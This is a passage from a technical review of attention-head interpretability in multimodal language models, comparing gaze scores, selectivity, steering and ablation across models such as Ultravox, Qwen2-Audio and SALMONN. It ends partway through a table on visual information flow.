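Head attribution compares attention with a measure based on ablation. In *Inherited Heads*, Das instead compared two attention-based scores and tested which one finds heads that can control a model's answer.

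Each recording contained six people reading aloud for five seconds each. Das ranked the heads of three audio models by gaze score and by selectivity, which ignores how much attention a head gives the audio overall. Das then steered the top 100 heads of each ranking towards one speaker at a time, using the same edit and bias of 10,000 that Gandikota and Bau used for comic panels. The test targeted each of the six speakers in 50 new recordings, making 300 trials. A program compared the model's description with the six transcripts and counted it as a failure if it matched none of them.

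| | Qwen2-Audio | SALMONN | Ultravox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in both top hundreds | 69 | 37 | 4 |
| Described the target, top 100 by selectivity | 98.3% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Described the target, top 100 by gaze score | 64.7% | 80.7% | 1.7% |
| Described the target, two random sets of 100 | 6.0%, 15.3% | 17.0%, 18.7% | 45.3%, 52.7% |
| Matched no speaker, top 100 by selectivity | 1.3% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
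| Matched no speaker, top 100 by gaze score | 14.3% | 15.3% | 69.7% |

When Das steered the heads with the highest gaze scores in Ultravox, the model usually gave a description that matched nobody, compared with 40.0 per cent of trials without steering. It also described the target less often than it did without steering (8.0 per cent).

The heads that steered well typically attended to the audio more than most heads did. The median head in the selectivity ranking attended to the recording more than 88 per cent of all heads did in Qwen2-Audio, 92 per cent in SALMONN and 62 per cent in Ultravox. But if Das had selected the 100 heads with the most attention to the whole recording, the list would have left out 52 of the selectivity-ranked heads in Qwen2-Audio, 64 in SALMONN and 93 in Ultravox.

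### How far the Ultravox result goes

In Ultravox, the heads with the highest gaze scores have an average layer of 6.2, while those with the highest selectivity have an average layer of 22.8. Steering any 100 heads in the early layers might garble the output, whatever their scores. Steering a random set of 100 heads from those early layers would settle this, but Das did not run that control. The random sets in the table came from the layers of the selectivity-ranked heads, so they aren't a fair comparison for the gaze score in this model.

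Das also tried to show that high attention itself makes heads worse for steering, but among the hundred Ultravox heads chosen by selectivity, the amount of attention made almost no difference once depth was matched. When Das first split these heads in two, the half with less attention to the audio steered correctly in 85.0 per cent of trials, compared with 64.7 per cent for the half with more. But the halves also differed in depth. When Das matched them for depth, they scored 68.7 and 67.7 per cent, even though one half gave the audio 2.5 times as much attention as the other.

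Das tested six cases, including Ultravox, Qwen2-VL and two image layouts for Bunny. Heads with high gaze scores steered better than a random set in every case except Ultravox, though only just in Qwen2-VL. Heads chosen by selectivity steered better than those chosen by gaze score in four cases, and their results were indistinguishable in the two Bunny tests.

Weighting attention by the size of the values recovered a little of the loss. Using the lengths of the value vectors raised the result for Ultravox's gaze-score heads from 1.7 to 16.0 per cent, and including the output projection raised it to 20.3 per cent. Even then, 63.3 per cent of descriptions matched no speaker. The correction replaced only one of the top 100 heads in the selectivity ranking. Small values therefore explain only part of the difference between the rankings.

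All three audio models ran with their weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, which could have changed the rankings. Das cites an experiment on GPT-2 in which 4-bit precision lowered a method's score for recovering important connections from 0.96 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. For Ultravox, 94 of the 100 heads were the same on different recordings, but rounding could distort every run in the same way, so the rankings still need checking at higher precision.

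### Where the redirected attention comes from

Steering Ultravox towards a speaker increases the attention on that speaker. Das measured where this added attention came from and found that, at the steering strengths that worked best, most of it did not come from the other speakers.

| Bias | From the other five speakers | From the prompt's text | From the start-token sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |
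| 10,000 | 6.9% | 36.8% | 56.3% |

With a much weaker bias of 2, the other speakers supplied 82.1 per cent. A bias of 5 already gave 98.7 per cent accuracy, so the extreme setting barely improved accuracy.

The softmax explains the change. Adding $B$ to the target's scores and subtracting it from the other speakers' scores before the softmax multiplies the target's weight by $e^B$ and the other speakers' weights by $e^{-B}$. The softmax then rescales all the weights to sum to one. Suppose a head gives 0.02 of its attention to the target, 0.18 to the other speakers and 0.80 to text and the sink. With $B = 2$, the target's share rises to 0.15, and all of the increase comes from the other speakers. With $B = 5$, it rises to 0.79. The other speakers' share can fall by at most 0.18, so more than three quarters of the increase comes from text and the sink.

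Das notes that an obvious next experiment is to change only the sink's scores, leave the speakers' scores unchanged, and see how much of the effect remains. Until someone runs it, the steering results show that these heads can control the answer, but not that they normally do so by shifting attention between speakers.

The edit also disturbed the selected heads more than random ones. For each head, Das found the smallest group of tokens that normally receives 80 per cent of the head's attention. With a bias of 5, this group lost at least a tenth of that attention in 75.8 per cent of cases for the selected heads, compared with 54.7 per cent for random heads from the same layers.

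### How widely random controls vary

Das drew five random sets of heads for each of several comparisons to see how much random sets differ. Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the group being tested. The table lists the percentage of trials in which steering each set produced a description of the target speaker.

| Model | Heads in each set | Five random sets, lowest to highest |
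|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | 13.3, 14.2, 15.0, 15.8, 15.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 7.5, 10.0, 16.7, 18.3, 23.3 |
| SALMONN | 26 | 3.3, 3.3, 8.3, 30.8, 38.3 |
| SALMONN | 74 | 6.7, 6.7, 19.2, 24.2, 45.0 |
| Ultravox | 29 | 0.8, 15.8, 32.5, 38.3, 65.0 |
| Ultravox | 71 | 15.0, 20.0, 20.8, 21.7, 40.8 |

The 29 Ultravox heads under test scored 38.3 per cent. They look highly effective compared with the lowest-scoring random set, but much worse than chance selection compared with the highest-scoring one. Using larger sets doesn't reliably solve this problem, since the spread between random sets narrowed in Ultravox but widened in Qwen2-Audio.

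The standard deviation for the smaller Ultravox sets is about 24 percentage points, so estimating their average with a standard error of 5 points would take about 24 sets. Testing more recordings would not help, because most of the uncertainty comes from which heads the researcher happened to draw. A confidence interval calculated by resampling the recordings would therefore be far too narrow.

Kadir and Sonntag found an even wider spread in Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question about them. Their steering score is the probability of the right answer when a set of heads is steered towards the correct photograph, minus that probability when the set is steered towards a wrong one. Random sets of 100 heads with matching layers scored from -0.34 to 0.84. The twelve sets they selected by attention scored from -0.30 to 0.17, and none was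 reliably better than its random sets.

Random ablation gives much more consistent results in some models than in others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated a random ablation with eight more draws in each of three text models. The results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B and 3.49 points in OLMoE, and in Pythia 1B the variation between draws dominated the result. According to the paper, a single draw is adequate when random ablation has a small effect in a consistent direction, but a researcher can only know this after trying several draws.

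*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) used patching rather than attention to find heads that affect false answers in five multimodal models. Ablating one group of these heads lowered the rate of false answers, and ablating another group raised it. Ablating random heads left the rate almost unchanged, averaged over five random sets. This average is more reliable than a result from a single set, but it does not show how much the five sets varied. The opposite effects of the two selected groups also illustrate a limit of attention scores, which have no sign and so cannot separate heads that help from heads that hurt.

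### Heads a model can follow but does not need

Steering and ablation can give different results for the same heads. Kadir and Sonntag steered their twelve sets of heads and also blocked each set's attention to the image while the model answered a question about a photograph with four options. They measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, then subtracted the fall for a photograph that showed none of the options.

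Blocking the heads that Kadir and Sonntag found with Gandikota and Bau's method made no measurable difference. These heads scored -0.009 when found using comics and -0.002 when found using photographs. Heads chosen by attention from the question's words, when the question asked the model to find an object, scored 0.116 and 0.126, and both sets beat all 250 of their random controls.

This advantage remained when the random heads were matched on image attention mass as well as layer. This is some of the clearest evidence that the amount of attention doesn't make a head necessary, because the model could do without the random heads even though they attended to the image about as much as the heads they were matched to.

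The heads a model needs also depend on how it has to answer. Park and colleagues found the most important heads by measuring attention from the answer, but heads found this way scored only 0.030 and 0.010 in Kadir and Sonntag's experiment. The difference may come from the tasks. Park and colleagues' models had to write out the coordinates of a box token by token, and could attend to the image again at each step. Kadir and Sonntag used the probabilities of the four answer letters from a single run, so heads that work mainly while the model is writing had little chance to affect the result.

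### Finding heads that do almost nothing

Searching for heads that a model can do without also tests whether attention shows which heads matter. Researchers have often assumed that a head is inactive if it gives most of its attention to the first-token sink. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with others in 14 text-only models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families.

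They tested six measures, each with and without an adjustment for the layer. Two used only attention weights, two used the lengths of the value vectors, and two used the length of the head's output. The measure that worked best overall is the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for all the heads in its layer:

$$s(l,h) = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert r_i^{(l,h)} \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'=1}^{H} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert r_i^{(l,h')} \rVert}$$

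Here $r_i$ is the head's weighted average of values at token $i$, $T$ is the number of tokens and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. With a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if the length of its output is less than a tenth of the layer's average.

For each question in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed the heads that fell below the threshold on that question. They varied the threshold to see how many heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. On average, they could remove 4.61 per cent of heads when they selected them by attention to the first token, and 12.18 per cent when they used the best of the other measures for each model.

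Choosing the best of eleven measures separately for each model gives the alternatives an advantage, so a fairer comparison uses the same measure throughout. In the three models whose figures are listed side by side, relative output length identified 8.60 per cent of heads as removable, compared with 2.64 per cent for attention to the first token. Output length also ranked among the best three of the twelve scores in 13 of the 14 models. The first-token attention rule came first in a few models but did especially badly in the OLMo-2 family, where it never identified more than about 2 per cent of heads as removable.

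The attention rule was also less stable across datasets. To label 15 per cent of an OLMo-2 model's heads as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed an attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The heads labelled inactive were mostly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. With the rule based on output length, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA, and the labelled heads were spread across the layers in a similar way on both.

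None of this involved images or audio, but it suggests that a head's output shows better than its attention pattern whether a model can do without that head. In Ultravox, though, accounting for the size of the values improved the gaze-score ranking only slightly.

### Attention mass as a first filter

Attention mass is still useful for narrowing down the candidates, largely because it takes little compute to measure. Gandikota and Bau ranked every head of Qwen3-VL-8B with 3,000 runs and no training or labels. Head attribution takes 10,000 runs for one photograph. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, that is about 0.81 hours per photograph on one graphics processor, or about 160 hours for all 200 photographs.

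There is also a mathematical reason to start with attention. At any token $i$, what a head copies directly from the image cannot be longer than its attention mass times the longest transformed value among the image tokens:

$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} A_{ij} W_O v_j \Bigr\rVert \;\le\; a(l,h)\,\max_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

A head that puts almost no attention on the image can copy almost nothing from it, unless the value vectors are unusually large. A head that puts more attention there can copy more, but it may not copy anything useful. Attention mass is therefore better for ruling heads out than for ranking the rest.

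Experiments support using attention scores as a first filter, followed by a stricter test. Kang and colleagues' localisation method worked far better when it combined a threshold for attention mass with a measure of how compact the attention was. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used patching to find 32 heads that outperformed the 100 with the highest gaze scores. But 23 of the 32 were among those 100, so patching only the 100 would have found most of them with less than a tenth of the work.

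A filter based on attention has to keep a large share of the heads. In Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN, keeping the half that attend most to the audio would retain most of the heads Das selected by ranking their selectivity. In Ultravox, the same filter could lose a substantial share of them, because the median selective head was only at the 62nd percentile for attention to the audio. The researcher also has to measure attention from several tokens.

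Even a generous filter will discard heads that collect image content from the words of the question instead of from the image.

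## Whether specialist heads belong to one modality

Many of the heads that pass ablation or steering tests locate the part of the input that is relevant to a question. Text tasks require the same ability, so these heads may have had it before the model was trained on images or audio. If so, the labels "image head" and "audio head" describe how researchers found these heads, and the heads' function is not specific to either modality.

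### What multimodal training could change

Gandikota and Bau lean towards the view that heads learn to attend to images during visual training. They suggest that a small set of heads can learn to select the right panel of a comic strip only if the image tokens keep the panels distinct. An encoder trained only to match whole images with captions may not produce such tokens. This would explain why steering worked best in models whose developers trained the encoder together with the language model.

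Model size does not explain the pattern. The best steering result was 38.7 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 39.0 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter version. InternVL3.5 reached 64.0 per cent with 2 billion parameters and 62.7 per cent with 8 billion. But the models with frozen encoders also use lower-resolution images and different text backbones, so Gandikota and Bau present the encoder explanation as a hypothesis.

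Under the hypothesis, training could alter the heads' query and key matrices so that the heads respond to images, or alter the image tokens so that existing heads respond to them. If only the tokens changed, the gaze heads would be text heads that a better encoder had made usable for images.

### Text heads that survive visual training

Two multimodal models with the same text backbone can share most of their top image heads. This suggests that the backbone influences which heads specialise in images, but similar visual training could also have given the same heads the same new function. Comparing a multimodal model with its text-only predecessor is a better test of whether the heads inherited their function from the backbone.

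*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* compares Qwen3-VL-8B with the text model Qwen3-8B, using 128 text questions to find the 58 heads in each model that attend most to the relevant evidence. The models had 46 of these heads in common, while two random sets of 58 would share about three. In Gemma 3 12B, 34 of the top 39 heads were the same before and after instruction tuning.

Both models answered text questions, so the result shows that most text-retrieval heads kept that role after visual training, but not that they also retrieve images. Visual training may have changed the role of some heads, since 12 of the 58 were new to the list.

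### Choosing audio heads without any audio

In *Inherited Heads*, Das tested whether heads chosen on text can control a model's use of audio. The written version of the speaker task has six transcribed passages, labelled "Segment 1" to "Segment 6", and a question about one of them. Das ranked a text-only model's heads by selectivity on this task, then steered the heads at the same 100 positions in the audio model.

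| | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model used for ranking | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Vicuna-13B |
| Backbone during audio training | Trained | Frozen | Frozen, with small added matrices |
| Described the target, text-ranked heads | 95.0% | 85.0% | 80.8% |
| Described the target, one random set | 12.5% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Heads also in the audio model's top 100 | 66 | 71 | 74 |
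| Overlap expected by chance | 24.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The top heads cluster in certain layers, which makes overlap more likely. To account for this, Das calculated the chance figures by drawing random heads from the same layers as the real ones. This raised the expected overlap between two lists of 100 heads to 20 or more, compared with about 10 in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox and about 6 in SALMONN when layers are ignored.

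Audio training could not have created the heads in Ultravox, because the backbone's weights never changed. The result shows that many heads that select a written passage also select a stretch of speech. Yet Ultravox also had the largest gap between heads ranked on audio and heads ranked on text. On the same 20 recordings, the audio-ranked heads reached 98.3 per cent, about 13 points more than the text-ranked heads. The gap was about 8 points in SALMONN and less than one point in Qwen2-Audio. Identical weights therefore do not guarantee that a head works equally well on both kinds of token.

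The Qwen2-Audio comparison is less direct because no text-only version of its trained backbone exists. Das instead used a related model with the same arrangement of heads. The overlap in head positions suggests that the two models share some training history.

The heads may select a segment by its place in the sequence instead of by its content, because Das kept the six segments in the same order in every recording. Results from images provide some evidence against a simple position rule. In Qwen2-VL, heads found with six panels side by side also steered the model when the panels were stacked, with 59.2 per cent success, compared with 32.5 per cent for random heads. Stacking turns each panel from 24 short runs of tokens into one continuous block, so a head tied to fixed token positions could not select the same panel in both layouts. However, 80 of the 100 heads were also on the list for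 stacked panels, so this did not test a separate group of heads.

### Why sharing may not be what makes the heads work

Das split each audio model's top 100 heads into those that were also in the text model's top 100 and those that were not, then steered each group separately. The groups differ in size, which strongly affects how often steering succeeds. In Ultravox, it succeeded in 28.3 per cent of trials with the top 25 heads, 69.2 per cent with 50 and 98.3 per cent with 100. Das therefore compared each group with the average of three random draws of the same size from the same 100 heads.

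| Heads steered | Qwen2-Audio | Ultravox | SALMONN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the text model | 97.5% (66 heads) | 95.0% (71 heads) | 77.5% (74 heads) |
| Same number, drawn from the 100 | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| Not shared with the text model | 27.5% (34 heads) | 38.3% (29 heads) | 59.2% (26 heads) |
| Same number, drawn from the 100 | 64.4% | 44.4% | 51.1% |

The shared heads could steer the models without the others, but so could almost any random two thirds of the original hundred. In SALMONN, the random subsets did better than the shared heads. A head seems to be useful for steering if it is in the audio model's top 100, whether or not it is also in the text model's.

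This comparison could not have revealed much, because the random draws also consisted mostly of shared heads. Of Ultravox's 100 heads, 71 were shared, so any draw of 71 had to include at least 42 shared heads, and the actual draws were about 70 per cent shared.

In Qwen2-Audio, the unshared heads scored 27.5 per cent, below all three random draws (35.8, 68.3 and 89.2 per cent). But if sharing made no difference, they would still score below all three draws a quarter of the time. In SALMONN, the unshared heads scored slightly above the average of their random draws.

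A sharper test would compare Ultravox's 29 unshared heads with many sets of 29 drawn only from its 71 shared heads. Each set would need to match the unshared heads in selectivity in the audio model, since the shared heads could otherwise work better only because they rank higher on the audio list.

The success of the text-ranked heads is also not independent evidence, because each text list contained all the shared heads, which could already steer the audio models by themselves. The results show that a text-only model is a good place to find heads that can control the use of audio, but not that these heads work because they are useful for text.

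### The same number, spoken and displayed

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the Wang-led teams behind SparseMM and AudioKV, tested whether one set of heads finds the same information in different modalities in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*. They hid a six-digit number in a long video and asked, "What is the secret number?" In one version, synthetic speech read out the digits, with the picture unchanged. In the other, a banner showed the number for one second, with the soundtrack unchanged.

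Wang and colleagues scored each head by its attention from the question to the speech or banner, applied the same correction as in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, and kept the top 5 per cent.

In each of the eight models that accept both audio and video, 69 to 83 per cent of the top heads were the same for speech and banner. Random lists would have shared fewer than three heads. The full rankings also agreed closely, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.92. The examples came from only three pairs of a video and a number, but the agreement persisted when Wang and colleagues left out any one pair.

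Wang and colleagues then compared related models on text retrieval. Their 18 models included text-only models, models that also accept images, and models that accept audio as well. Head rankings stayed similar as developers added modalities. In the SALMONN models, the correlation with the image-and-text model they came from was at least 0.97. Wang and colleagues conclude that adding audio and video mostly extends the backbone's existing retrieval heads to new kinds of evidence.

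The high overlap may depend on the target being a number. The banner shows written digits, so the model has to find and repeat the same string in both versions. When Wang and colleagues compared spoken digits with ordinary pictures, the rankings agreed less. The experiment is therefore good evidence that models share heads between spoken and displayed words, but weaker evidence that they share heads between a dog's bark and a photograph of a dog.

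*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* also suggests that content matters more than modality. Across six models, the list of heads for finding a sentence and the list for finding a picture shared 51 per cent of their members on average. When the same sentence was shown as an image, the overlap with the text list rose to 79 per cent, even though the model received the sentence as image tokens.

Switching from text to pictures changed the list of top heads only a little more than making the input longer did. The lists for text and pictures overlapped by 51 per cent, and the lists for finding pictures in inputs of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens overlapped by 60 per cent.

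Some results point to a more specialised group of heads. Park and colleagues masked their Visual Retrieval Heads in four models and, separately, masked heads found by earlier scores for copying text or reading text in images. Masking the Visual Retrieval Heads did much more damage than masking the others when the model had to draw a box around an object. But the scores also differed in which tokens' attention they measured and how they added it up, so modality alone may not explain the difference.

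### Removing the heads that speech and banners share

Wang and colleagues also ablated heads by setting their output to zero, because overlap between lists does not show that a model needs the heads on them. For comparison, they ablated three random draws of heads from the same layers. Removing the top 5 per cent of heads stopped all four models from retrieving spoken numbers and most displayed ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy on spoken numbers fell from 98.3 per cent to zero, but only to 96.9 per cent after random ablation.

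They then tested a much smaller group, the heads that ranked in the top 20 for both speech and banners. There were 14 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 10 in SALMONN Pro 4B, fewer than 2 per cent of all heads. Removing this group also reduced retrieval of spoken numbers far more than removing random heads did. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it reduced retrieval of displayed numbers too.

The table shows losses on eight tests that are not about hidden numbers, in percentage points, after subtracting the average loss from random ablation. The "picture heads" are a group of the same size that Wang and colleagues chose for finding ordinary pictures.

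| Test | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: shared heads | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: picture heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: shared heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: picture heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 5.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| CV-Bench (spatial perception) | 16.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| MMStar (general image questions) | 12.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 9.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | -5.2 |
| MMMU (expert-level questions) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
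| MMMU-Pro (harder version) | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | -1.0 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 22.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 8.2 | 3.0 | 18.8 | 2.3 |

The shared heads mattered more than the picture heads in 15 of the 16 comparisons, even though every test involves images. The drop in performance without the shared heads was statistically significant on four tests in each model. A head must score highly in two searches to count as shared, but in only one to count as a picture head. The stricter requirement may help exclude heads that did well only because of a quirk in one set of examples.

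These results make it hard to describe the shared heads as serving audio or vision alone. But zeroing a head also removes whatever it copies from text, so the losses may reflect weaker processing of the question as well as the picture. None of the eight tests is text-only, and a text-only test would show whether the heads still perform the function they seem to have had in the backbone.

Wang and colleagues also used the attention of 16 retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to choose the page that answers a question about a document. The right page came first for 56.5 per cent of questions, compared with 38.0 per cent for random heads. Training the model so that these heads attended more to relevant pages raised the figure to 62.5 per cent.

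### Different leaders in a shared population

The length of the list also affects how specialised the heads appear. In *MULTATTNATTRIB*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied how to use attention to find the passage or image that supports an answer. They used two methods to score the 1,536 heads of Qwen3-VL-30B on 90 examples.

Let $\bar a(E)$ be a head's average attention to each evidence token, and $\bar a(R)$ its average attention to each token in the rest of the document. The attention score and the replacement score are

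$$s_{\text{att}} = \frac{\bar a(E)}{\bar a(E)+\bar a(R)}, \qquad s_{\text{rep}} = \bar a(E)-\bar a'(E)$$

where $\bar a'(E)$ is the attention to the same positions after other content of the same size has replaced the evidence. Both scores also give more weight to heads with concentrated attention.

A made-up example shows how the two scores differ. A document has 100 image tokens, which contain the evidence, and 900 text tokens. A head always gives 0.40 of its attention to the image and 0.45 to the text, which is 0.004 per image token and 0.0005 per text token. Its attention score is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.0005), or about 0.89, so it looks like an excellent image head. But if it attends just as much to an unrelated replacement image, its replacement score is zero.

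Tran and colleagues call the replacement method causal mediation analysis. It tests how the evidence affects the head's attention, but it does not show that the model needs the head, because it does not test the head's effect on the model's answer.

They made separate lists of heads for text and images and measured overlap by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on either. With the replacement score, overlap rose from 0.143 for the top four heads (one of four shared) to 0.379 for the longest lists (about 55 per cent of each list). With the attention score, it fell from 0.333 (two of four) to 0.212 (about 35 per cent of each list).

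Some overlap is automatic as the lists grow, because lists that contained every head would match completely. The decrease under the attention score is therefore more informative. Tran and colleagues suggest that this score tends to select heads with modality-specific attention. In the made-up example, heads score higher if they have a general preference for image tokens, which would put different heads on the image and text lists. The replacement score removes any preference that does not depend on the evidence.

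Tran and colleagues conclude that the highest-ranked heads are modality-specific, while the wider population of heads is largely shared across modalities. For example, one of the top heads for text ranked last for images. But the claim about the highest-ranked heads depends heavily on lists of only four heads, and even one head shared between lists that short is far more overlap than chance would produce.

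They also report that the top text and image heads have negatively correlated ranks, but this is partly a result of how they chose the heads. They calculated the correlation only among heads on at least one of the two top lists. If the lists barely overlap, most of the image heads rank high for images and low for text, and most of the text heads do the reverse. The correlation is then negative even if image and text scores are unrelated across all the model's heads.

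The replacement score gave a similar pattern in three other models, where the top-50 lists for text and images shared between 38 and 42 heads. The overlap is less impressive for Gemma 4, because all of its top 20 heads are in the five layers that can attend to the whole input, and those layers contain only 80 heads. If the top 50 are also in those layers, two random lists of 50 heads drawn from them would share about 31.

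### Early, middle or late layers

Studies place specialist heads at different depths, partly because they use different scores and tasks.

| Study | Model (number of layers) | Score | Task | Position of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Attention mass and concentration, favouring early layers | General image questions | Early heads mattered most in ablation |
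| *Inherited Heads* | Ultravox (32) | Gaze score | Describing one of six speakers | Layers 0–18, average 6.2 |
| *Inherited Heads* | Ultravox (32) | Selectivity | Describing one of six speakers | Layers 10–30, average 22.8 |
| Gandikota and Bau | Qwen3-VL-8B (36) | Gaze score | Describing a comic panel | Mostly layers 20–28 |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | Attention from the answer to the object | Drawing a box | Layers 14–19 |
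| Wang and colleagues | Eight audio-visual models | Attention to evidence, corrected for the question | Finding a number in a video | Middle and later-middle layers |
| Tran and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B (48) | Replacement score | Finding the source of an answer | Images: layers 22–36; text: early to late |

The heads that respond to a particular question are mostly in the middle or later layers. Both results that point to early layers come from scores that increase with total attention.

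Gandikota and Bau provide evidence for the later position that does not depend on attention weights. They put a random letter on each comic panel and asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the letter on a particular panel, with and without an instruction to read in reverse. They then took the average difference between the two residual streams and added it at one layer during a run without the instruction. The answer switched to the letter on the panel counted from the other end only when they added the difference between layers 20 and 28, which contain most of the gaze heads.

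In all four models that Tran and colleagues studied, some of the top 20 text-retrieval heads were in earlier layers than any of the top 20 image heads, which first appeared about a third of the way through the network. Both kinds appeared in the middle and late layers. This fits Kim and colleagues' suggestion that some early heads do processing that only text needs, but Tran and colleagues did not test this idea.

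The depth of specialist heads can vary even within one task. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, the picture-finding heads identified in the 64-layer Qwen3-VL-32B changed with input length. Heads selected only for 8,000-token inputs had an average layer of 33.1, compared with 52.4 for those selected only for 128,000-token inputs. A head's depth is therefore weak evidence of its modality unless the heads being compared were identified using the same task and input length.

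### The dispute over Bunny

Models without gaze heads would be the clearest evidence that inheritance from text is not enough to produce them. Gandikota and Bau's strongest case compared Bunny-3B with Ovis1.5, which uses the same type of image encoder. Steering worked well in Ovis, whose developers trained the encoder further, but did worse than guessing in Bunny, whose developers froze it.

Das could not reproduce this failure, and steered Bunny well above chance with the panels in a grid or in a row. But the signal used to find the heads was weak. In Bunny, attention to the requested panel was 1.5 to 1.7 times its level after Das shuffled the panel labels, while the same ratio was several times higher in Qwen2-VL.

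Image cropping could explain the disagreement. Some image processors scale a picture until its shorter side fits, then keep only the central square. For a row of six square panels, that leaves only half of each of the two middle panels. Gandikota and Bau noticed this problem in Ovis, InternVL and the LLaVA models, and squeezed the whole strip into a square to avoid it. Their list of corrected models does not include Bunny.

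When Das deliberately cropped the row of panels, Bunny's steering success fell from 38.3 to 15.8 per cent, about chance. The ratio used to find gaze heads also fell to about 1, so the attention no longer distinguished the requested panel from the others. Cropping can therefore make a model with usable heads appear to have none.

This does not prove that cropping caused the original result. A model missing from a list of corrections may still have received the right images, and Gandikota and Bau did not release the code they used for Bunny. The two experiments also differed in the number of strips, panel size and method of judging answers.

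Cropping also does not explain why the original score was below chance. Bunny would succeed in one trial out of six if it always described the same panel. With 50 heads steered, it succeeded in only 1.7 per cent of trials, even though the judge marked just 4.7 per cent of answers as incoherent. Gandikota and Bau report that stronger steering made the model refuse to answer, which might explain some of the gap.

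Das also considered whether the original method failed because it measured attention at the wrong time. In Bunny, 72 of the top 100 heads stayed the same when attention was measured during the answer instead of at the end of the prompt, so timing is unlikely to explain the failure.

Without Bunny, the case that gaze heads require a trained encoder depends mainly on the two LLaVA models. Their steering results were above chance but weak, and the weakness may be partly because the panels were squeezed. SALMONN is a counterexample from audio. Its developers trained only about 0.24 per cent of its parameters, all outside the audio encoder, yet heads chosen by selectivity steered it reliably. To settle the question for images, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the encoder frozen and one with it trained, and test both on images in which every panel is clearly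 visible.

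## How information travels from the image to the answer

Heads that attend to an image may copy its content directly to the last token of the prompt, or to the words of the question, from which it then reaches the last token. Finding these heads does not show which route the content takes.

### Through the question or straight to the last token

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, traced how information travels from the image to the answer in four LLaVA models by blocking attention between groups of tokens. (They are not the Zhang-led team that studied attention sinks.) They used six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door was made of wood or metal, with about 900 examples of each. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly. For each layer, they blocked attention in a window of nine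 layers around it and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in the earliest layers lowered this probability by about 60 per cent on average. Doing the same around layer 10 lowered it by an average of about 21 per cent for four of the six question types. Patches outside the objects named in the question accounted for most of the early drop, while patches showing those objects accounted for most of the drop around layer 10.

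Stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability of the answer by up to 30 per cent, mainly in the middle layers. Stopping it from attending to the image made little difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first collect general information about the picture, then details of the relevant objects, and that the last token gets this information from them. The logit lens showed the right answer emerging at the last token in the middle layers, at first with a lowercase initial letter, which later layers changed to a capital.

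The early drop is hard to interpret. In the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the image receives most of the attention in the first layers. If the same is true here, blocking attention to the image would greatly increase the text content that heads write, which could cause part of the drop.

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* reports a different route. Kim and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to name the main object in a photograph. They kept only the small group of heads they had identified as sufficient using head attribution, then blocked image content from reaching the text tokens, one token at a time.

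Blocking the words of the question from receiving image content had little effect. The most important token was the final colon of the prompt, and the next most important were pieces of the word "ASSISTANT", which marks the start of the model's turn. When only the colon and two of those pieces could receive image content, the model kept 97.7 per cent of its score for the right answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the question first travels to these tokens, where certain heads then retrieve the matching image content. They had already ablated most of the other heads, so the experiment shows that this route is enough, but the intact model may also use others.

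They also found that only some of the image tokens covering the object supplied the content, along with a few from the background. The background tokens may hold information about the whole picture, like the encoder sinks that Luo and colleagues found in the same model.

### Why the route depends on the task

In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the disagreement. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two pictures that had different answers. In the run on the first picture, they replaced the vectors of all text tokens except the last, in every layer, with those from the run on the second picture. The image tokens then supported one answer and the replaced text tokens supported the other.

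| Task | Pictures | Answer followed the text tokens | Answer followed the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | Coloured shapes | 0.0% | 100.0% |
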